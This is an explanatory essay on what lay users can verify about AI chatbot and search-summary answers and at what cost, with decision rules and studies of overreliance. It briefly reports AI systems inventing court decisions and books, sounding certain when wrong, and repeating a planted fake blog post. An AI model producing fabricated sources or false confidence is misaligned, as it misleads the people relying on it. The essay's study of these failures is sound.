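# What lay users can verify about AI outputs, and at what cost

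## What it means to check an AI answer, and what a check costs

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. It uses a language model, which is software that has learned from enormous amounts of text which words are likely to follow which. Many chatbots search the web before they reply and link to pages they found. Search engines now work in a similar way. Google places a machine-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) notes that more than two billion people see these summaries.

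Many people who ask AI questions are lay users, meaning that they have no training in the subject they are asking about. A surgeon asking about inheritance tax is a lay user too. Lay users cannot judge the answer from their own knowledge, so they either trust it or check it. Checking, or verification, means taking any further step that helps to find out whether the answer is right, such as opening a link or phoning a pharmacist. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) reports that Google prints "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses" under every AI Overview. That warning leaves out what to check, how to check it, and how much effort checking takes. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites American surveys in which about half of the adults who use chatbots for news report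 seeing information they believe is wrong, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true.

Everyday AI answers in 2026 are mostly right. Google's Overviews answered 91% of 4,326 test searches correctly in February, according to The Star, and four of the six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested on same-day news scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions. But no single error rate covers all subjects, because error rates vary with the topic, the difficulty of the questions and the unit counted. Major models failed 57% of the financial questions in a study described in Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026). In another test, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

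### Splitting an answer into claims

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, and even a short answer contains many. Xu and colleagues collected an Overview about the 2026 NFL draft, the yearly event at which American football teams pick new players. It had two sentences, a schedule and a list of channels, with links attached. The researchers used a language model to break it into 13 claims. The opening sentence became two claims: the draft runs from April 23 to 25 in Pittsburgh, and its main events take place at Point State Park and Acrisure Stadium. Each start time also became a claim (Round 1 on Thursday at 8 p.m. Eastern, and so on), as did most of the channels and streaming services. Anyone could apply the rules by hand. Each claim states one fact and uses names instead of pronouns, so that it makes sense alone. The rules exclude advice, praise and opinion because nobody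 can look those up.

Even so, the list of 13 claims omits ESPN, which the Overview names as a broadcaster, and its first claim still combines a date and a place. Two annotators checked the lists for 100 Overviews and found only 24 faulty claims out of 1,379, but 273 missing facts. A lay user who splits an answer into claims by eye will probably miss some facts too.

Splitting an answer into separate claims is worthwhile because a mostly correct answer can still contain an inaccurate one. A reader who confirms Pittsburgh still has to check Saturday's start time. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.7% of the 12,681 claims chatbots made in conversations on 60 issues scored as accurate. Yet 367 of the 1,448 conversations, about a quarter, contained at least one claim that did not.

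### Five questions about a claim

Once a claim stands alone with a citation behind it, a user can ask five different things about it:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does the claim appear in it?
3. Is the source reliable?
4. Is the claim true?
5. Is anything important missing?

A claim can be supported, meaning that the cited page contains it, and still be false. Asked when Bob Marley's old house in Kingston, Jamaica, became a museum, Google's Overview gave the date as 1987 and linked to three pages, all of which exist, The Star reports. One is a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella posted photographs from a visit, with no opening date. Another is a travel blog that is inexact about the date. The third is a Wikipedia article that contained both 1986 and 1987. A reader who saw 1987 in the Wikipedia article and stopped there would have found the claim supported, but the museum opened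 on May 11, 1986, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported it the next day. The Overview gave only one date, with no hint of the conflict on the Wikipedia page that might have made a careful reader suspicious.

Some AI citations name sources that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions made up by an AI system (Biswas and Lin, *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026). Other answers mention a source but give the reader nothing to look up. Biswas and Lin imagine a chatbot that gives an applicant a Friday deadline "according to the agency's official notice" and never shows the notice. They found that 31.9% of 368,644 replies from saved conversations contained wording that invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved files may have lost some links that users saw on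 screen, so the real gap could be smaller.

A real, high-quality source may also contradict the claim that cites it. Google's Overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the Hall's own website, which lists him among 165 inductees. Xu and colleagues found a similar error about Artemis II, the crewed Moon mission of 2026. The Overview described the craft as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page described a loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. Across the 98,020 claims in their study, the quality of the sources and the fidelity of the claims to them were largely independent, so readers can infer little from a source's reputation about whether it supports the claim.

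People rely on the source's name anyway. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes interviews with twenty users by the Northwestern University researcher Nick Hagar and colleagues. Participants scanned the citations for outlets such as CNN, often without clicking. Some spoke of a "transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust the AI that cited it. This reasoning goes from the source's reliability to the claim's truth without checking whether CNN published the claim.

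Even if the reader clicks and finds the claim, the page may be worthless. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and named himself the winner. A day later, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory.

Good sources are sometimes wrong too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which includes a small fact-check of chatbot conversations, mentions "zombie statistics", bad figures that keep circulating because people repeat them. Some appeared even in reputable works such as Encyclopaedia Britannica. A lay user can therefore check a citation correctly and still end up with a false number.

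A true claim can also mislead by leaving out a caveat. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots over ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A reader in another part might even find an official page confirming the rule, and would still have the wrong idea of their own rights. Missing caveats are the hardest fault for a lay user to find, because the answer contains no sentence about them to look up.

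A linked page's failure to support a claim is also weaker evidence against the claim than it seems. In the February test, more than half of the correct Overviews linked to pages that did not fully support them, so a user who rejected every unsupported claim would have rejected many true ones.

### The parts of verification cost

Some checks take almost no effort. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death. Directly below that answer was a Daily Mail headline about the death, so a glance was enough to suggest the answer was wrong. Most checks take more than a glance, and they can require several kinds of resources.

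| Part of the cost | What the user gives up | Can a lay user estimate it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes spent opening, reading and comparing pages | Roughly, from the number of claims and links |
| Money | Subscriptions, tests, an expert's fee | Usually, since someone quotes a price |
| Delay | Waiting for a reply or an appointment before acting | Usually, once there is a date |
| Skill | Knowing where to look and how to read what is there | Poorly |
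| Attention | Concentration that other tasks also need | Poorly |
| False alarms | Correct answers that the check leads the user to reject | Hardly at all |

A thorough check takes a lot of time. The average Overview in the study by Xu and colleagues held 12.9 claims and 8.1 links, so a reader who looked for each of 13 claims on each of 8 pages would face up to 104 comparisons. Nobody does this, and it wouldn't be worth the time for a football draft. Checking the links rarely costs money, since the researchers met paywalls on only 262 cited pages, under 1% of the total. Consulting an expert can cost money, and it can also mean a delay even when the conversation is short. A call to a pharmacist may last three minutes, but someone with a question at midnight has to wait until morning.

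Skill is hard to estimate because users need the knowledge they lack to see how much they lack. One participant in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the chatbot until it made something up that the expert could recognize as invented. Other participants lacked this kind of expertise, and in two cases a user preferred the answer with the most mistakes.

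Checks also have to be repeated, because a check covers only the answer on the screen, and the next person to ask may get a different one. Xu and colleagues ran many trending searches again on later days. When both searches produced an Overview, the text was identical in 0.06% of cases. Some of the difference is proper updating, since trending topics change, but a friend who says "I looked that up last week" may have checked a different answer.

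False alarms belong among the costs although users seldom count them. Let *p* be the share of claims that are wrong, *d* the detection rate (the share of wrong claims that the check exposes) and *f* the share of right claims that the check leads the user to reject. Of all the claims the user rejects, the share that was in fact correct is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

A crude check becomes less useful as the AI's answers improve, because a larger share of the claims it leads the user to reject are right. If 10 of 100 claims are wrong, and a check exposes 80% of the wrong claims but also casts doubt on 10% of the right ones, the user rejects 8 wrong claims and 9 right ones. If the AI improves so that only 4 of 100 claims are wrong, the same check removes about 3 wrong claims and nearly 10 right ones, so three quarters of the rejections are mistakes. A lay user can't do this calculation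 in advance, because they don't know how often the AI is wrong on the question at hand, how many of its errors the check would expose, or how many right claims it would cast doubt on.

### Why fluent writing hides errors

Readers have always been able to check human writers with little effort by noticing how they write. Someone who doesn't know a subject well tends to misuse technical words, be vague about dates or contradict themselves between paragraphs. These signs are useful because a person's writing usually gets worse where they lack knowledge.

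A language model can write fluently and still be wrong. Suzgun and colleagues found that the six chatbots they tested answered 79% of news questions correctly in Hindi, against 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models write fluent Hindi, but their searches returned English-language pages whose details differed from those in the Hindi reports. Across all the languages, failures to retrieve the right material accounted for over 70% of the errors. Because these errors occur before the model starts writing, an answer based on the wrong page reads as smoothly as one based on the right page.

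The mistakes tend to look reasonable. In the fact-check of chatbot conversations mentioned above, most of the incorrect statements were errors such as slightly wrong numbers and invented books by real authors. Tone is a poor guide too. CJR cites research by the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, in which chatbots could sound certain when wrong and tentative when right. Biswas and Lin point out that a page of search results puts rival documents side by side, while a chatbot's reply may give the claim, the name of its authority and a description of the evidence in one voice. The reader then doesn't see the disagreement between sources that might have alerted them to a mistake.

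### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

People trusted machines too much or too little long before chatbots. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes both problems. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another case, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

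Researchers studying cockpits, ships and control rooms named these failures. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They wrote that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which often happen because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the fault is. The same arithmetic applies to the user's false alarms described above. For AI answers, the usual terms today are "overreliance", accepting wrong outputs, and "underreliance", rejecting right ones.

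Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. The standard review is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). It separates errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. The chatbot counterparts are believing the 1987 date and failing to notice a missing caveat. Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation centers on attention. When several tasks compete for it, operators become complacent and stop watching the one that the machine seems to be handling. They found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

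That older verdict needs some care when applied to chatbots, because an operator watching gauges through a long shift is in a different position from someone who asks a chatbot one question at home, with time to spare and a search engine at hand. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, found the same two-sided pattern. Trust in the chatbot helped participants when its first answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

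## Deciding which answers are worth checking

Someone who checked every claim in every AI answer would often be better off not using AI. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots regularly, concludes that AI saves time only where prompting, checking and repairing together take less time than the work they replace. Because of the effort involved, some participants had cut back on AI even for tasks it could in principle do. People who keep using it have to choose which answers to check, ideally by weighing the effort of a check against the loss it is likely to prevent.

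### The decision rule

Let *p* again be the error chance, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of right answers rejected. Let *L* be the loss from acting on a wrong answer, *F* the loss from rejecting a right one, and *c* the cost of the check itself. A user who doesn't check faces an expected loss of *pL*. A user who does check pays *c*, still loses *L* when the check misses an error, and loses *F* when it casts doubt on a right answer. Comparing the two shows that a check pays when

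*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*.

The left side is the expected loss the check prevents, and the last term on the right is the expected loss from false alarms. High stakes alone never justify a check, because the quantities on the left are multiplied together. If the check can't expose the error, the left side is zero however much is at stake.

For example, suppose an AI is wrong 9% of the time, the rate at which Google's AI Overviews failed in the February test, and a two-minute check exposes 70% of wrong answers. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the check costs about 67 cents. (*The Value of Time in the United States* estimates the value of an hour at roughly $19, based on experiments that varied prices and waiting times for passengers of the ride-hailing company Lyft.) Ignoring false alarms, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer would cost the user more than about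 $11. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, that threshold rises to about $95.

The table gives the break-even loss for checks of other lengths, with the detection rate held at 70%. Its top row uses an error rate of 36%, the share of election answers with a factual error in the test reported by Bloomberg Government.

| Chance the answer is wrong | 30-second check | 2-minute check | 20-minute check |
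|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | $0.66 | $2.65 | $26 |
| 9% | $2.65 | $11 | $106 |
| 1% | $24 | $95 | $952 |

Users who dislike putting a price on their time can compare the minutes a check takes with the minutes a wrong answer would waste. At a 9% chance of error, a check is worthwhile if the wrong answer would waste more than about 16 times as long as the check takes, which is about half an hour for a two-minute check. At a 1% chance, the multiple is 143, so the wrong answer would have to waste nearly five hours.

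False alarms raise these thresholds. Suppose the check wrongly flags 5% of correct answers and each false alarm costs the user $5. The break-even loss then rises from $11 to $14 at a 9% error chance, and from $95 to $131 at 1%. The increase is larger at 1% because the check has fewer errors to catch. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for faulty citations, similarly concludes that language models are worth using for this task only where faulty citations are common or a person reviews what the tool flags.

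Users can also ignore an answer. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) works out when a reader should ignore, trust or verify an AI summary. Suppose a right answer is worth *V*, a wrong one does damage *D*, and a check costs *c* and always shows whether the answer is right. Checking is then best only when the chance that the answer is right lies between *c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*. For an answer worth $10 if right and costing $30 if wrong, a $1 check makes sense when the answer has between a 10% and a 97% chance of being right. Below that range the answer isn't worth the cost of checking, and above it the reader can trust the answer without checking. If the check costs $7.50 or more, the range disappears, and the reader can only trust the answer or ignore it.

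Paying for a more reliable AI can replace some of the checking. In a numerical example in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), one model gives false answers 20% of the time, and another, at six times the price, does so 13% of the time. The cheaper model with extra checking is better value overall only while fewer than about a quarter of users have a lot to lose from a mistake.

### Opening hours and a medicine dose

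PPC Land's *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim audit finds* describes an audit of local recommendations by an OpenAI model with web search, which gives some idea of how likely an answer about a shop is to be wrong. Evidence contradicted at least one claim about 20 of the 182 businesses (11%). The auditor tested 1,257 claims, about seven for each business, so the chance that the opening hours in particular are wrong is probably lower. That chance is also uncertain, because the auditor could not settle 479 claims.

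If the chance of a wasted trip is 2%, a two-minute check is worth doing only if the trip would cost more than $48, and a 30-second look at the shop's website only if it would cost more than $12. A wasted round trip of forty minutes costs about $13 at $20 an hour, so the quick look is just about worth it and the longer check isn't. Neither is worth it for a shop around the corner.

A mistake about opening hours can also keep people away from a place that is open. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) gives an example in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet ruled out a restaurant as closed on Thursdays, although the data it had retrieved listed the restaurant as open. A user who believed this would eat somewhere else, losing little but never finding out that the answer was wrong.

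Checking a medicine dose is worthwhile at almost any plausible error rate. Suppose a parent has asked a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a child and could spend ten minutes, or $3.33 worth of time, phoning a pharmacist. Even if the answer had only a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the pharmacist caught only 70% of wrong doses, the call would be worth making if a wrong dose would cause a loss of more than about $4,800. A serious overdose is worse than that, and few parents would put a price on it. A false alarm would usually mean a short delay.

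The real error rate for doses may be far higher than one in 1,000. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* scored chatbots on adjusting older patients' doses to suit their kidney function. The chatbots' scores ranged from −19.0% to 95.2%, and their answers got worse as kidney function fell and the number of medicines rose. The call is worth making anywhere in that range, so a parent doesn't need to know where a particular chatbot falls.

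### How people choose

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. They most often looked for more information online, reviewed the sources the AI had given, or read what other people online had said. They were least likely to compare several chatbots or ask the AI how confident it was.

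Respondents' most common reason for checking AI answers was to get the facts right for themselves (58.5%). Other reasons were to be sure before passing information on (52.2%), to test the AI (39.8%), and because the subject was important (38.9%). But 79% rated it important to know when the AI was unsure about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that fact-checking takes too much time, although one person interviewed before the survey expected to skip the sources when in a rush.

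These figures are self-reported, and "some of the time" covers both a person who checks every other answer and one who checks one in fifty. Results also vary widely between surveys. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany or Switzerland. Of these, 38% said they always checked, 51% checked selectively and 11% never did. The 38% is probably too high, because the researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and some participants who claimed to check everything also admitted to relying on AI summaries without question. The paper also cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which only 27% of German users checked AI content.

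The participants' explanations are more useful than the percentages. A quarter of participants said they decided whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error. For example, they would check an answer for a university essay but not a piece of general knowledge. One participant described something close to the decision rule. They were more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when they knew too little to judge the answer, and when the answer seemed illogical.

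Others went by gut feeling and checked only when an answer seemed strange. This takes no effort, but it misses errors that look reasonable, as AI errors often do. It also leads users to check correct answers that happen to be surprising. In practice, lack of knowledge seems to have discouraged checking, although it should encourage it. Ryser and colleagues blame most failures to check on missing expertise, and one participant explained, "I thought ChatGPT was reputable." *The Decision to Verify* cites an earlier study in which several people considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

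### Effort against benefit

People who skip checks may still be weighing the effort against the benefit, even if they don't calculate either. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often choose to overrely on AI, accepting its answer when engaging with the task seems to take too much effort for what they would gain by getting it right.

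Five studies tested this with 731 participants, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so participants could find the error by following the line. In small mazes the highlighting made no difference, since people could easily solve those themselves. In the largest mazes it reduced overreliance. A path written out in words, such as "left, up, right", was harder to follow and helped no more than having no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong exits.

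Higher pay also led participants to accept fewer wrong suggestions in a study where 114 people earned one cent for each correct maze in one half and 50 cents in the other. Both results fit the effort-benefit account, but mazes suit it unusually well because anyone who sees a line cross a wall knows for certain that the suggestion is wrong. A lay user reading an answer about inheritance tax has no such conclusive sign of an error.

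Later experiments give the account mixed support. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) asked 180 people to classify distorted images by accepting the AI's label or choosing one themselves. One group earned a flat reward for correct answers and accepted the AI's label about half the time. A second group earned less for accepting a correct label but got a bonus for choosing the correct one themselves, and accepted the AI's label 13% of the time. A third group could earn a larger bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low, and accepted its label 20% of the time.

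The incentives changed how much effort people made, as the account predicts, but had much less effect on accuracy, which was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Both bonuses also made participants less willing to accept the AI's label on images where the AI was the better judge. Some people gamed the system by choosing to answer for themselves and then entering the AI's label. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), highlights another study with a similar result, in which three interventions reduced overreliance in some settings but generally left people no better at telling good advice from bad.

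The clearest evidence against the account comes from *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025). In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed an invented disease in pictures of virtual creatures, with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. For one group the disease was mild and the promised bonus was £1.50; for the other it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50. If people weigh effort against benefit, the second group should have accepted less bad advice. They took longer to decide, but they followed the AI's wrong advice more often.

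Johnson suggests that the task left participants unsure of their own judgment and that they deferred to the AI under pressure. In terms of the decision rule, their detection rate was poor and extra minutes did little to improve it. The experiment is small, though, and its two groups rated the importance of the diagnoses about equally, so the higher stakes may not have felt much higher. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that caring more about an answer is enough to catch its errors. Like these participants, lay users can often spend more time on an answer without judging it any better.

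### When leaving answers unchecked is rational

A person can accept some wrong answers and still be following a good policy, if those errors matter too little to justify checking every answer. Much of this research nevertheless treats accepting a wrong answer as a failure. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, a flight simulation study, applies the more tolerant standard to people who monitor machines. It first works out the best rate of monitoring, so that an operator's attention can be compared with that rate rather than with constant watching.

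The case for deferring to the AI starts from accuracy. If the AI is right 91% of the time and the user's own guess is right half the time, a user who overrules the AI on a hunch will usually make things worse. Holstein and colleagues show that deferring can make sense even for a user who is more accurate than the AI. Let *A* be the AI's chance of being right, *H* the user's chance when working alone, *e* the effort that takes, and *G* the gain from a right decision, with *L* again the loss from a wrong one. A rational user accepts the AI's answer when

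*A* ≥ *H* − *e*/(*G* + *L*).

If a right decision gains $5, a wrong one loses $5 and working alone costs $1 of effort, the last term is 0.10. A user who would be right 80% of the time working alone should then accept the answer of an AI that is right 70% of the time, because the extra accuracy is worth no more than the $1 of effort.

For lay users, *H* is often low. In *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children*, a study at a Saudi Arabian emergency department, only 24.5% of caregivers had given their child an accurate dose. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found a mean accuracy of 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini on patients' questions about cancer drugs. The studies cover different medicines and tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a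 parent's guess is less accurate than a chatbot's answer.

However, this argument only rules out replacing the answer with a guess. A parent can do better than either the chatbot or their own memory by phoning a pharmacist or reading the leaflet in the box. Whether that is worth the effort depends on the decision rule, which requires an error rate for the question at hand.

Lay users seldom have an error rate to work from. The 9% figure for Google's AI Overviews comes from a test by the AI company Oumi, which used a set of difficult factual questions that Google considers unrepresentative of real searches. Oumi also scored only the answer to the question asked, not the additional facts in the Overview. Figures for other subjects are much worse. According to DW, the German broadcaster, a study by 22 public media organizations found that four AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of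 the time. For a user with $20 at stake and a two-minute check available, checking is worthwhile at an error rate of 9% or higher, but not at 1%.

A user can rationally defer to an AI without knowing its error rate, *p*. The expected loss rises in proportion to *p*, so a user who thinks 1% and 17% equally likely can act as if the rate were 9%. But users are likely to underestimate the rate, because an unchecked error often looks like a success, as it would to the diner who went elsewhere on Thursday. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn an AI's true accuracy only by checking; unchecked use leaves them too optimistic. When the simulated users could see others relying on the AI without checking, checking collapsed.

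Even users who check answers are slow to learn how often an AI is wrong. If it is wrong 9% of the time, a user has a 39% chance of checking ten answers and finding no errors. Professional auditors face a related problem. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that the rarer an AI's errors are, the harder it is to establish whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. In the worst case, signals from the models can't replace answers that someone has checked against the truth. The first few checks on an unfamiliar subject are worth somewhat more than the decision rule implies, because the user also learns something about later answers from them.

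Users usually know more about the other quantities, such as what they plan to do with an answer and how long a check would take. They can start with the claim they are about to act on and ask how much time or money they would lose if it were wrong. Ignoring false alarms, a two-minute check that exposes 70% of errors is worth doing even at a 1% error rate if a wrong answer would waste more than about five hours, but not even at a 36% error rate if it would waste less than about eight minutes. Between those limits, the decision depends on the error rate, so the user has to judge how far to trust the AI on that subject.

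## Judging an answer by reading it

The easiest way for a user to check an answer is to read it critically, which takes a few seconds and needs no other page, tool or person. But a reader can find an error this way only when it conflicts with something already available to them, such as another sentence in the answer, arithmetic or their own knowledge.

Conflicts inside the answer are the easiest to find, because the reader doesn't have to know the subject. If an answer says that a painter was born in 1931, died in 1987 and lived to 66, at least one of the three figures is wrong, although reading alone won't show which. The reader can find such conflicts by comparing each name, date and number with the other places it appears, and the opening summary with the details below it. The reader can catch other errors with arithmetic. A $10,000 loan at 5% a year can't cost $5,000 in interest in its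 first year, and the shares of a household budget can't add up to 120%.

Sometimes the reader also knows enough to object. A parent who reads a toddler's dose larger than the adult dose on the packet at home has good reason to stop. On most unfamiliar subjects, though, a little knowledge doesn't help much. For example, an AI Overview wrongly gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's house became a museum. A curator in Kingston might see the mistake at once, but a reader who knows only that Marley died in 1981 might be suspicious of 1975 and would find 1987 as plausible as 1986 or 1995.

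Reading an answer exposes an error only if the reader finds it implausible, and people who know least about a subject find the widest range of answers believable. Many chatbot errors are slightly wrong numbers or dates, which are easy to believe. A missing caveat doesn't conflict with anything the reader believes.

Researchers have measured how often people catch errors by planting wrong answers and counting how many get through.

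### Wrong answers that a simple sum would expose

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three studies with 1,372 people, using seven Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. The best-known puzzle of this type asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents. Many people first think 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Someone who reads "10 cents" in a chatbot's answer can find the mistake with simple addition and no outside knowledge.

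Participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o as they worked on the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. In the first study, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access used it on just over half of the puzzles. When they used it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. If rejecting an answer counts as detecting an error, they caught about one in five wrong answers by reading them, but also rejected 7% of the right ones.

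People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot, they solved 71.0% when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so the wrong answers misled some people who would otherwise have solved the puzzle. The test is hard in one respect, because the planted error was always the answer that comes to mind first, so the chatbot often confirmed what a hasty reader already thought.

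Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third study, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Each extra 10 points of confidence still went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer, so feeling sure after reading an AI's answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

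Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for this behavior, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They accept that deferring to a better judge can be sensible. They then tested whether circumstances change this behavior.

In their second study, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice, which was 74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it. Hurried people who rejected the advice had trouble finding the right answer themselves. Across the three studies, participants under time pressure corrected only 6% of the chatbot's wrong answers, about 12 percentage points less than participants without it.

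In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while participants without pay or feedback rejected 20.0%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. In the experiments on stakes described earlier, people who tried harder were often no more accurate, but effort helps with these puzzles because a reader can work out the answers.

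Even so, paid participants missed most of the wrong answers. They scored 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on the puzzle they did without it. The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and the feedback may matter more. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home isn't told moments later that it was wrong.

Participants who reported more trust in AI were more likely to accept its errors, and those who did well on a two-minute reasoning test were more likely to catch them.

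### Questions that leave nothing to work out

Most factual answers can't be checked with arithmetic. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet seldom records such details, and the model used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. An answer with the wrong color reads as well as one with the right color, so participants could check it only against memory.

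Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted blank replies, random typing and explicit statements of not knowing as declining, and counted even a hesitant guess as an answer. The table shows how often people declined when they earned nothing for accuracy.

| Study | How the AI's answer reached participants | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, from a live model | 36% | 6% |
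| 1b | On request, from saved answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, from saved answers | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | On request, from saved answers | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% |

The figure without AI may be lower in Study 2 because participants there also had to rate their confidence, which could have encouraged guessing. Their average confidence on a 100-point scale was about 30 without AI and 76 with it. Study 4 is the closest to using a search engine, where an AI summary appears whether or not the user wants one.

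When people weren't paid for accuracy, they answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, a drop of about two thirds. If the AI's answers had only replaced "I don't know" responses, the number of correct answers wouldn't have fallen. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people gave up answers they knew or could have reached. Some of the lost answers would have been lucky guesses, but the result is still evidence against the idea that readers will notice when an AI contradicts what they remember.

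In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Payment helped people with AI a little, raising their accuracy from 7–11% to 14–17%, but paid participants without AI got 27–33% right. Where people had to ask for the AI's answer, payment also made them ask less often. Even when paid, people with AI declined at most 8% of the time, although declining would have saved most of them money.

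These results matter for checking because people often look something up when they don't know it. A reader whose doubt disappears on seeing a fluent answer may never check a second source. This is an inference, since Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked anywhere else.

### Physicians trained to question AI

If readers miss errors because they lack knowledge, experts should miss fewer, especially those who have learned how chatbots fail. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions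 as well as the usual medical references.

Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9% and the group with errors 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

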